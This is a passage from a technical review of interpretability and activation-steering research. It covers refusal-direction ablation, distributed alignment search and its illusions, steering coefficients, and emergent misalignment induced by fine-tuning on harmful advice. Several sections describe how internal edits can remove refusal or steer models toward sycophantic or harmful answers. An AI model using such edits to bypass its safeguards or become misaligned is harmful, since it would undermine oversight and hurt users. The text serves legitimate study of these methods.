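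Some of the overlap could still come from the method, because ten of the 11 directions are computed by subtracting the same average over benign prompts. Even if two category averages and the benign average were all perpendicular to each other and equally long, the two differences would have a cosine of exactly 0.5. The shared part might represent little more than a difference from these benign prompts. It does affect behavior, but the cosines alone can't show that the model has a common representation of refusal.

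### One sufficient direction and a one-dimensional encoding

Removing a single direction can be enough to stop a behavior even when the code has more dimensions. In the transformers that place numbers on a circle, removing one of the two coordinates would ruin exact addition, though half of the code would remain. A decision can also depend on many kinds of information that later layers combine into one signal. Removing that signal stops the behavior but doesn't show how many dimensions the information occupied earlier. The refusal results fit this pattern well, since Joad and colleagues found varied internal features behind a nearly uniform effect on refusal rates.

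Showing that the encoding itself is one-dimensional requires testing what information is inside the direction and what is outside it. Guerner and colleagues propose that a concept's subspace should contain all the information about the concept, and the rest of the state should contain none. They calculate both amounts as if the subspace and the rest of the state varied independently, so that correlations like the one between verb and grammatical number don't count against the correct subspace.

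Grammatical number nearly meets this standard. One dimension, found with LEACE, held a large share of the information about number, and removing that dimension left other information relatively intact. Changing the state along it also controlled whether the next verb was singular or plural in two language models. The same approach did not control grammatical gender in French.

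## When copying one learned direction does more than copying the whole state

Besides using class averages or classifiers, researchers can find a direction by training it on how well patching it changes the output. Patching the trained direction often changes the output more than copying the entire state does, even though the entire state includes everything along that direction. Researchers who judge the encoding by the number of directions or the size of the output change could then conclude that it is more compact and easier to change than it is.

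### How distributed alignment search works

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a part of a network's state that plays the role of one variable in a simpler causal model. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it as an alternative to trying groups of neurons one by one, which misses variables that share neurons. For a single direction, the steps are:

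1. Choose a layer and position, and start with a random direction d of length 1.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and save the two states, h and h_source.
3. Replace h with h + ddᵀ(h_source − h) and finish the base run. The new state has the source's position along d and matches the base state in every other direction.
4. Work out what the simpler model would output if its variable took the source's value. The training loss is the cross-entropy, which falls as the network gives that output a higher probability.
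5. Adjust d to lower the loss, leaving the network's weights alone, and repeat with other pairs.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy. To find several directions, DAS learns a rotation of the state, swaps some of the rotated entries and rotates back.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the units add up to more than 1.8. The base input (0, 1) gives units of (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Giving p the source's value should change the output to "true", but copying either unit alone leaves the total below 1.8. Copying the source's position along the direction d = (0.94, 0.34) gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88. The network therefore encodes p along a single direction that spans both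 units.

DAS also worked on trained networks. Geiger and colleagues trained networks to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. They then tested whether the networks first computed if each pair matched. Copying the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search gave the predicted output 60 percent of the time, while DAS reached 100 percent in some settings.

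They then ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance on the task. It made no progress in small networks, but its score rose as they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They take this as a check that DAS can't build entirely new behaviors from random structure. But an untrained network has not learned the variable, so a large enough search space can evidently raise the score without any learned encoding.

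### A dormant pathway

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) points to CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks that Arora and colleagues released in 2024. In trained language models, patching a single DAS direction typically scores two to three times as high on this benchmark as patching the whole state. This is puzzling because the direction is only part of that state.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives one possible explanation. In its example, a network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second value plus the third, so it equals x. The first value is disconnected because it doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant because it could change the output but is always zero. Only the third carries x to the output.

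Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third value into the base state gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Copying the position along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1). The output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, even though the third value, which normally carries the number, is still 1. The two states differ in the disconnected first value, and copying along this direction turns part of that difference into a change in the dormant second value.

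Makelov and colleagues tested whether a learned direction relied on a dormant pathway in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 has 3,072 neurons, but its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the rest of the model. They split the direction into a part that the output weights map to zero and the part that remains, and patched along each one. If the direction relies on a dormant pathway, removing the part that maps to zero should shrink its effect. They also patched the whole layer and checked which part differed more between the two kinds of input.

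The task was again to complete sentences about Mary and John, and the variable was whether the repeated name came first or second at the start of the sentence. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction above 100 percent means the wrong name is ahead on average.

| What the patch copies | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
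| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that later weights ignore | 0% | 13.9% |

(For the residual stream, the "later weights" are those that three name-copying heads use to decide where to attend.)

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its ignored part, and copying the whole MLP state slightly strengthens the original answer. The residual-stream direction passes the same test. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones of a similar scale and found a direction with an even larger effect when they added the change from patching it to the real layer's output. The MLP's position between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it therefore seems to matter more than anything it learned. They expect such directions in most MLP layers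 that sit between two communicating components. A 100-dimensional MLP subspace had the same problem.

They acknowledge that the MLP might instead hold two signals about name position that cancel out, and that patching one direction might separate them. They consider this unlikely because many layers would then have to contain strong signals that almost exactly cancel.

### Illusion or latent structure

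In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They apply the test to the third value in the small network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the real carrier of x. The part of that direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so by this test the real carrier would also look like an illusion.

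That calculation depends on leaving the part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, brings the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues expected it to weaken the effect further. The test still fails because the illusory direction also gives 5 after the same steps. With only one output, the readable part of every direction lies on the same line, so the test can't tell them apart. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's weights read up to 768 dimensions.

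A second objection is that the hidden values have no special status. If we rotate the axes of the small network, the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries x, and the other two become disconnected and dormant. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network, but reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with other components, which seem to have different functions.

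Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. In their run, DAS scored about 4 percent in the MLP and 70 percent in the residual stream. But when several components contribute to the same behavior, a low score for one doesn't rule out its contribution. Wu and colleagues got 0 percent from each attention head in layer 8 alone, although their results suggest that these heads together supply much of the signal. The −8 percent from copying the whole MLP state is better evidence that this layer normally contributes little.

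Their criticism of a second experiment is more convincing. To change facts such as where the Eiffel Tower is, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only return the source's answer. The experiment with names used unseen names and sentence templates for testing.

Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as "latent causal structure". This view is compatible with much of what Makelov and colleagues found, since a dormant pathway is part of the network. But the difficulty of moving an answer through that pathway is evidence about what an intervention can make the network do, which may have little to do with how the network encodes name position.

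### Why a part can exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz show that a part can exceed the whole even without a fully disconnected or dormant direction. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient, which gives how much the answer's score changes for a small step in each direction. To first order, meaning that the score changes in a straight line, copying the whole state changes the score by

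G = w · Δ.

Copying only the position along d adds (d · Δ)d to the state, so its effect is

e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ).

If d₁, …, d_n are perpendicular directions that span the state, then Δ is the sum of its parts along them, and

e(d₁) + … + e(d_n) = w · Δ = G.

The effects of the parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts, taken together, move the answer in the opposite direction.

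In their example, the input changes only the first entry of the state, so Δ = (1, 0), but the output depends equally on both entries, so w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state has an effect of 1. The best single direction, about (0.924, 0.383), lies halfway between Δ and w, 22.5 degrees from each.

| What the patch copies | Change in the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Best direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
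| Perpendicular direction | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |

Copying along the best direction loses a little of the real change in the first entry but adds 0.354 to the second, which the input never changed. The perpendicular direction cancels that addition. This negative effect comes from how we divided the change, so it isn't evidence that the network contains a second signal opposing the first.

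If θ is the angle between Δ and w, and θ is less than 90 degrees, the largest effect of a single direction relative to the whole is

e_max / G = ½(1 + 1/cos θ).

| Angle | Best single direction, relative to the whole |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 45° | 1.21 |
| 60° | 1.50 |
| 80° | 3.38 |
| 85° | 6.24 |

As the angle between the direction the input changes and the direction that affects the output approaches 90 degrees, the effect of copying the whole state approaches zero, but the effect of copying the best single direction does not. At 90 degrees, the input changes nothing that affects the output, as in the dormant-pathway illusion.

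The formula also holds for averages over many input pairs if all the pairs share one gradient direction, with Δ replaced by a weighted average change. Copying along either the gradient or the average change then gives the whole-state effect, and only directions between them exceed it. The maximum effect is the same however many directions are copied, short of the whole state, so a large effect is weak evidence of how many dimensions the encoding has.

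### Changing only the training objective

Cross-entropy keeps rewarding a larger effect until the patched network is almost certain of the source's answer, even if the unpatched network is much less certain when given the source input. To measure the consequences, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions on 90 tasks, including grammar, sentiment, facts and names, in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

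They started with the final state at the last position, just before the model computes its scores. Everything that affects the next token passes through this state, so copying all of it has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. Copying at least one single direction had a clearly larger effect in 1,124 combinations of model and task, and copying the direction learned by DAS with cross-entropy did so in 1,096 of them. The median effect of copying that DAS direction ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-state effect across models.

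They then trained from the same starting directions with a squared error that penalized any distance from the effect of replacing the input. The effects of the resulting directions differed from that effect by a median of 3 percent. Since only the loss had changed, most of the excess must have come from the original loss.

The angle also predicted how large the excess could be. On tasks with two possible answers, in models that don't cap their final scores, the largest effect calculated from the angle before any training had a median error of 2.1 to 5.6 percent, depending on the model. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, at which the formula gives a largest effect of 3.3 times the whole-state effect.

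DAS exceeded the whole state even on pairs designed to keep the patch from copying unrelated information, which could move the answer back and lower the whole-state effect. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, for example, the source may replace "senators" with "minister", which changes the noun as well as its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that differed only in number, and DAS still had the larger effect in all 84 cases. On unseen templates for the task with Mary and John, DAS also exceeded the whole state in all 13 cases, so the excess isn't just overfitting to the training pairs.

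The excess depends on the task. When the names task used twenty names instead of two, copying even the best single direction had less effect than copying the whole state in every model, probably because different pairs of names have different gradients. With 16 or more directions, DAS had more effect than copying the whole state in every case.

The largest possible effect, relative to the whole-state effect, also grew with model size, by a median of 24 to 41 percent per task from the smallest to the largest of three sizes within three model families. Researchers who compared models using DAS alone could easily mistake this growth for encodings becoming easier to change with scale.

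### Inside the network

At earlier layers, copying the state at one position usually has a smaller effect than replacing the input, because information also flows through other positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured the whole-state effect separately at 18,221 locations in their six smallest models. At 16,489 of these locations, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state.

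They also used a stricter reference, which allows for information that matters only in combination. It is the larger of the effect of copying a location's state alone and the effect that copying it adds when they also copy one other region in the same layer. At 4,300 locations, copying the whole state had no significant positive effect even by this measure, but copying the direction DAS learned did. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4 percent of the effect of replacing the input.

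Attention explains much of the excess. Copying a learned direction can make later positions attend more to the patched one, even where copying the whole state barely changes attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by holding all later attention patterns at their values from the base run. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on reviews like "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", averaged over 100 pairs of one positive and one negative review. The source is the negative review in half of the pairs and the positive one in the rest. The first column marks positions by their words in this example. Effects are percentages of the effect of replacing the input, and the whole-state column uses the stricter reference.

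| Location | Whole state | DAS | DAS with attention held |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 50% | 31% | 30% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 10% | 86% | 9% |
| "I", layer 16 | About 0% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Final state before the output | 100% | 298% | 298% |

With DAS, one direction appears to control most of the judgment at "cherished", but almost all of that effect disappears when attention is held fixed. At the final state, no attention follows the patch, so the excess there comes only from the angle. Across all locations, holding attention fixed removed 58 percent of DAS's total excess and left 90 percent of the total whole-state effect.

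The choice of training target also matters inside the network. Replacing the input normally has a larger effect than copying the whole state at one location. Directions trained with a squared error to match the effect of replacing the input therefore still had larger effects than the whole state at most locations. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used the same loss to match the whole state's effect at each location, the directions' effects came close to it.

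### What remains of the benchmark results

CausalGym ranks methods by the size of their effects, which favors a method trained to make effects large. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that its released code also swaps the token positions of the base and source inputs, which matters on 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this, the effects of class-average directions and probes rose nearly to the level of whole-state patching. DAS still had larger effects than whole-state patching on all 19 tasks at each of the five model sizes they reran.

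They then rebuilt the benchmark's maps of where each method works. Where DAS did best, its entire lead came from the amount by which it outscored copying the whole state. DAS had not found better places to intervene, so its higher score is not evidence that it located the information more accurately. Some conclusions held up, including the path that CausalGym had traced for words such as "ever", which need a word like "no" earlier in the sentence.

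A second published result is less secure. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues reported a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b that scored 109.8 percent, on a scale where copying the whole state scores exactly 100. A rerun gave 114.7 percent, but with an uncertainty range of 85.0 to 137.4, so copying this direction may not do more than copying the whole state.

### Whole-state patching as the reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting any learned effect alongside the whole-state effect at the same location. Whole-state patching involves no training, so a loss function can't inflate its result, and it takes only a few runs per input pair. If the learned effect is larger, the excess alone is not evidence about what the network normally does at that location. Repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed shows how much of its effect depends on changes in attention.

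The comparison should use a continuous measure of the output as well as accuracy. If both patches change every answer, their accuracies are equal even if one moves the scores three times as far. Whole-state patching copies everything, so it is a poor reference when a test requires other information to stay the same, for example when the test is to change a city's country but not its language.

In the small network of Makelov and colleagues, copying the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as copying the whole state, so matching that effect does not prove that the network uses a direction. A direction can also have a larger effect than the whole state and still be close to the one the network uses. Copying the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 reduced the right name's lead by 140.7 percent, against 123.6 percent for the whole state, but that direction closely matched the one that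 the name-copying heads read. Identifying the direction a network uses therefore still requires evidence about which components write to it and read from it.

When intervention difficulty is used as evidence, the effect of copying the whole state should be measured before counting directions. In GPT-2's layer 8 MLP, copying one learned direction removes almost half of the correct name's lead, but copying all 3,072 neurons removes none of it. The success of a single direction is therefore not evidence that the MLP encodes name position compactly, or that the model uses the MLP for name position at all.

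## How strongly a model must be steered

A steering vector, unlike a patch, is the same for every input. The difficulty of steering is measured by how far the researcher has to push the model's activations along the vector before the behavior changes. That distance depends on how the researcher built the vector and on the scale used to measure the push.

### From contrasting examples to a vector

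The most common method is contrastive activation addition (CAA). Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applies it to seven behaviors, including sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Each training example has one prompt with two answers, one sycophantic and one not. The researcher records the state at a chosen layer for both answers, subtracts one from the other, and averages the differences over N examples:

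v = (1/N) × sum of (h⁺ − h⁻).

While the model runs normally, the researcher adds αv to each state x. The coefficient α sets how strongly this steers the model, and a negative α steers it away from the behavior.

In the toy agreement network, the plural state minus the singular state is (3, 3, 3, 3), a vector of length 6. The singular state has a reading of −3 and each unit of α adds 6 to it, so any α above 0.5 changes the verb. If the researcher first rescales the vector to length 1, changing the verb takes an α above 3. A coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the vector it multiplies.

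### Why coefficients don't compare across models

The length of the states matters too. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that researchers usually report raw coefficients, although states in the residual stream get longer as models get larger. State lengths also differ between inputs at the same layer, and *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that they vary much more in Gemma models than in Llama or Qwen models.

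The format used to store a model's weights can affect how large a steering coefficient is needed. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), states at layer 10 of a Qwen model compressed to four bits had a length of about 430, compared with about 50 in uncompressed models. A coefficient of 60 in this model had similar effects to a coefficient of 2 in a Llama model, because both edits were about 14 percent as long as the states they changed.

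This percentage is the relative edit size, the length of the change divided by the length of the state:

relative edit size = ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength this way at every token, because a fixed coefficient could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

Relative size has its own weakness, because it depends partly on units that don't affect the behavior being changed. Both toy states have a length of 3.74, and the shortest edit that changes the verb is just over 3, so the relative size is about 0.80. If the network had a fifth unit that was always 20 and had no effect on the verb, the states would have a length of 20.3 and the relative size would fall to 0.15, although the network would encode number exactly as before.

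An edit's size can also be measured relative to the distance between the two class averages. On this scale, the toy edit has size 0.5 with or without the fifth unit, and an edit of size 1 moves an average member of one class to the average of the other. The result can differ greatly from a measurement relative to the state's length. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model toward fear, the states at the steered layers had lengths of 244 to 391, while the difference vectors had lengths of only 33 to 59. An edit as long as the state would have been about seven times as long as the difference vector.

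### Slopes and thresholds

Researchers also disagree about what to measure as steering gets stronger. Some measure the threshold, the smallest strength that changes the behavior by a set amount. Others measure steerability, the slope of behavior against the steering coefficient. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measure steerability with multiple-choice questions. They subtract the logit of the undesired answer from the logit of the desired one, average over questions, and fit a straight line to the averages at different coefficients.

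Suppose two behaviors both have a slope of 2, but the average logit difference starts at −4 for one and −1 for the other. The first needs a coefficient of 2 to reach zero, and the second needs only 0.5. The first coefficient is four times as large only because the logit difference started four times as far from zero.

A slope is only useful while the response is roughly linear. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that the expression of a trait in free text usually rises with the steering coefficient, peaks and then falls, while the text becomes steadily less coherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) likewise found the most harmful behavior at moderate strengths. Stronger steering made harmful answers rarer because the text became incoherent, so the drop doesn't show that the model became safer.

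### Steering a model into another language

Output language is a convenient test because it is easy to measure. Srivastav (*Steering the Language Axis*, 2026) steered seven models of about 1 to 27 billion parameters between English and Chinese, and tested Spanish in some of the smaller ones. To find a direction for each layer, Srivastav ran translated sentence pairs through the model, used PCA to extract the 150 main directions of variation, and kept the one that best separated the two languages. A steering coefficient of 1 equals the average gap between the languages along that direction.

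Steering Qwen 3.5-2B from English to Chinese at layer 18, with a coefficient of 5, produced text in which 99.4 percent of characters were Chinese. A random vector of the same length produced 2.7 percent. Steering from Chinese to English reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0 percent to 0.1 percent, while a random vector reduced it only to 86.6 percent. These differences show that the vector's direction matters, not just its length.

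A coefficient of 5 moves an average English state past the Chinese average by four times the distance between the two averages, to a state that ordinary Chinese text would rarely produce. Smaller edits sometimes work. At layer 20, a coefficient of 1 switched the model completely from Spanish to Chinese with little repetition. This is better evidence that the model normally uses something like this direction.

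Strong steering near the end of the network usually produced broken text. All 20 of Srivastav's sweeps through a model's full depth showed some failure of this kind, typically starting about three quarters of the way through. Counting Chinese characters doesn't detect these failures. On 200 science questions, moderate steering made Qwen 3.5-2B reason in Chinese 98 percent of the time and lowered its accuracy from 92 to 80.5 percent, mostly because answers were badly formatted. Under strong steering, the model wrote in Chinese every time but gave no valid answers.

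Srivastav also removed the direction by setting each state's position along it to the average over both languages. After removal at early and middle layers, Qwen 3.5-2B still wrote Chinese almost as often as before. Removal at the last layer cut the share of Chinese characters to 17.6 percent. Srivastav concludes that the direction is a useful part of a broader representation of language. Similarly, in the three-copy code from earlier, a hard enough push on one copy overrides the other two, but removing that copy changes nothing.

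### Is English easier to reach or just the default?

Steering toward English worked over a wider range of settings than steering away from it. The table shows, for each sweep, the share of outputs that were in the target language without heavy repetition.

| Model | Other language | Toward English | Away from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-2B | Chinese | 51.8% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Chinese | 46.2% | 14.7% |
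| Qwen 3.5-9B | Chinese | 82.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese | 36.5% | 13.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Chinese | 34.5% | 20.9% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Chinese | 46.4% | 11.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-2B | Spanish | 44.7% | 23.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Spanish | 35.9% | 20.2% |

At any one layer and coefficient, the two edits have the same length and point in opposite directions along one line, so the distance between the languages can't explain the difference. The difference alone doesn't show that these models encode English more simply.

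A default preference for English can explain why switching the model to Chinese takes a stronger push than switching it back. Suppose English states average −1 along the direction and Chinese states average 1, but later layers produce Chinese only when the reading is above 0.5. Switching from English to Chinese then takes a push of more than 1.5, while switching back takes only 0.5. The encoding is symmetrical, and the asymmetry comes from the later layers' cutoff. The last-layer ablation fits this account, since it placed every state midway between the languages and the model mostly wrote English, but that result covers only one layer of one model.

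Part of the gap may come from the scoring. In the Chinese experiments, Srivastav counted text as English if at least 80 percent of its characters were not Chinese, so text in any other script would also have counted as English. Text counted as Chinese only if at least 80 percent of its characters were Chinese, and even ordinary Chinese answers averaged 89 percent. The Spanish experiments used a language classifier instead, and their results still favored English, so scoring isn't the whole explanation.

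Steering between Chinese and Spanish showed no comparable advantage for either language, so a default preference for English seems more likely than a simpler encoding of English. To test this, researchers could record the reading at which the output switches in each direction. If it switches at the same reading both ways, and that reading is closer to the Chinese average than to the English one, the result would support a default preference.

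### Which behaviors are easy to steer

Bhattarai and Alhanai tried to predict steerability from the examples used to build the vector. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (V⁺ + V⁻),

where μ is the difference between the class averages and V⁺ and V⁻ are the total variances within the two classes. Across six models and 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety, its correlation with steerability was 0.76.

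Some of this may result from how the quantities are measured. A longer μ raises the ratio, and unless the researcher rescales the vector, it also makes each unit of the coefficient a larger edit. But length is unlikely to explain everything. The alignment of the individual differences with μ doesn't depend on their length, and it predicted steerability almost as well as the ratio did.

Bas and Novak reached the opposite conclusion. Across 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between vector separation and steering success was −0.05. Their measure ignores variation within each class. If two behaviors both have averages 4 apart, but the variances add up to 2 for one and 200 for the other, the separation is the same while the signal-to-noise ratios are 8 and 0.08. (The paper describes separation both as a difference in activations and as a difference in judged trait scores, so it isn't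 clear which one the correlation used.)

The two studies also define success differently. Bas and Novak measured it by the average trait score a judge model gave to free text. A trait the model already expresses strongly can score well even if steering barely changes it, and a trait that responds quickly can score badly if the chosen coefficients push it past its peak.

Free text also seems to be a harder test of steering. Raj chose steering strengths using multiple-choice questions and then had a judge score the models' open-ended answers from 0 to 4. For sycophancy, the average score was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. For hallucination, it was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction.

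Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering was more reliable across 36 multiple-choice datasets when the training differences pointed the same way and when the classes were well separated along the steering direction. Mixing very different tasks can hide such patterns. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested another predictor on tasks with different prompt formats and numbers of answers, and its correlation with steering success was only 0.18, which could easily be due to chance.

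### A true direction to compare against

In a real model, nobody knows the true direction for a behavior, so Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial states using a known direction. Each state combined a few randomly chosen noise features with an amount of the known direction that depended on the state's class. They then built a steering vector from the two classes and measured its cosine similarity with the known direction.

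The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this similarity, but only −0.33 with the number of active noise features and close to zero with how much the features overlapped. The ratio therefore mostly reflects how well the researcher has recovered the direction, and is weak evidence of how tightly the features are packed.

Simple arithmetic explains why. Averaging n independent examples per class leaves noise with a squared length of about (V⁺ + V⁻)/n, so the cosine between the estimated and true directions is roughly

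√(n × SNR / (1 + n × SNR)).

With a ratio of 0.01, 100 examples per class give a cosine of 0.71 and 900 give 0.95. With more examples, the behavior would look easier to steer even though the network had not changed. Noise also makes the estimated vector longer, which may be why Bas and Novak found that larger datasets gave shorter difference vectors that steered better.

The artificial states always had one true direction, so this experiment didn't test what happens when there isn't one. Braun suspects that the lack of a single true direction is often why steering is unreliable.

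### Crowded features and individual inputs

Overlap between features can still change how strongly a model must be steered. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered models along directions from sparse autoencoders and measured the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features crowded by many close neighbors tended to need smaller coefficients. The rank correlation between crowding and the smallest coefficient was −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B and −0.29 in Gemma-2-2B, both at layer 20.

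Khan and colleagues argue that a feature with close neighbors takes less steering because a push along it also pushes the neighbors. Suppose a feature has ten neighbors, each with a cosine of 0.5 to it, and all eleven promote refusal equally. A push of length 1 then has an effect of 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, while the same push on an isolated feature has an effect of 1. The crowded feature therefore needs a push only a sixth as large for the same effect, even though it contributes no more to refusal than the isolated one.

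In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that overlap also makes steering unpredictable for individual inputs. For each input, they compared the model's state on the original prompt with its state when the prompt also asked for a certain concept. The difference is the ideal steering direction for that input, which they treat as the axis of a cylinder. A steering vector averaged over many inputs has one part along this axis and another perpendicular to it.

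When Gao and colleagues shrank the sideways part, they had to steer harder to make the concept appear, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. The sideways part therefore lowers the measured strength needed partly by disturbing other things. They argue that it helps on some inputs and hinders on others, depending on which overlapping concepts it affects. The axis isn't enough to identify those concepts, because different combinations of concepts can add up to the same difference.

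In their tests, inputs with similar axes didn't need similar steering strengths (the correlation was −0.03). That fits the hypothesis, though it could also mean that the strength at which a concept first appears is a noisy measurement. The result doesn't conflict with Bhattarai and Alhanai's, since one can predict the average for a dataset without being able to predict single inputs.

### When the search is what costs

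Bas and Novak steered every behavior at layer 15. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that the best layer varied widely between concepts. A behavior that seems unsteerable at one layer may therefore be easy to steer at another. They argue that a useful single direction often exists but is hard to find.

One study counted how many combinations of layer and coefficient a search had to try before it reached 95 percent of its best result. Limiting the search to the 15 layers where the training differences agreed most cut the number of trials by 39.8 percent on average. Concepts whose direction changed more from question to question tended to take longer to search, with a correlation of 0.44.

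But even the best results for those concepts were worse, with a correlation of −0.46. So the search can't explain all of the difficulty, unless it kept stopping too early for these concepts. Some concepts probably fit a single direction less well than others.

### Behavior gained against capability lost

The definition of intervention cost includes a limit on damage. Raj applied such a limit by looking for the settings that changed behavior the most while keeping losses on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj did this for 56 cases, covering four models, seven behaviors and two steering directions, and then checked the chosen settings on new questions.

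| Allowed loss | Cases with a usable setting | Cases that held up on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behavior on new questions, so nearly all the failures came from lost capability. Raj applied the limit strictly, requiring the pessimistic end of a confidence interval to stay within it, so some settings may have failed only because there were too few test questions.

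Across all the settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Even in the settings that met the 3-point limit, accuracy on math word problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, although most individual drops were within the margin of error. Larger relative edits also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Steering that appears to do little damage on one set of tests may therefore do much more on another.

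### Narrow and general misalignment

Researchers can also compare how hard it is to induce two changes that would fit the same training data. Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A model that gave bad advice only about medicine would fit the training data too. Soligo and colleagues argue that general misalignment is easier to induce than the narrow kind, as *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

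Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a result consistent with this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task to see whether training could reach a different solution, and found no strong run that stayed better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. A schedule they didn't try may still lead to a narrow solution.

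If the narrow change does require stronger steering, the reason may be that it has to do more. A vector that makes every answer more harmful only has to push in one direction. To make only medical answers more harmful, the vector's effect also has to depend on the topic, even though the vector itself is the same for every input. The stronger steering would then be due to this added condition, and wouldn't show that the model encodes general harmfulness more compactly than harmful medical advice.

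Li and colleagues also question how widely the general solution applies. They extracted misalignment directions from copies of a model fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model fine-tuned on medical advice made it more misaligned. Rewriting the same content from advice into code, or the reverse, cut misalignment by about half on average. How easily a model learns something seems to depend on the form of the training data as well as on what the model already represents.

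The number of training examples needed to change a model's behavior can be misleading in the same way. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed enough to undo misalignment. Much of this effect depended on differences in response length. After the researchers equalized the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

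### Models that recover while being steered

A model may also need strong steering because it corrects itself partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them toward unrelated ones. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a mostly relevant answer, even though the steering stayed on throughout.

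Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 percent of its steered answers and improved in 3.8 percent. Four smaller models improved in less than 1 percent, and none of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. Recovery was most common slightly below McKenzie and colleagues' standard steering strength. Stronger steering made the text too repetitive for recovery.

A model can notice the mistake without detecting the steering. It seems to need only to read what it has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the same off-topic opening, it restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model.

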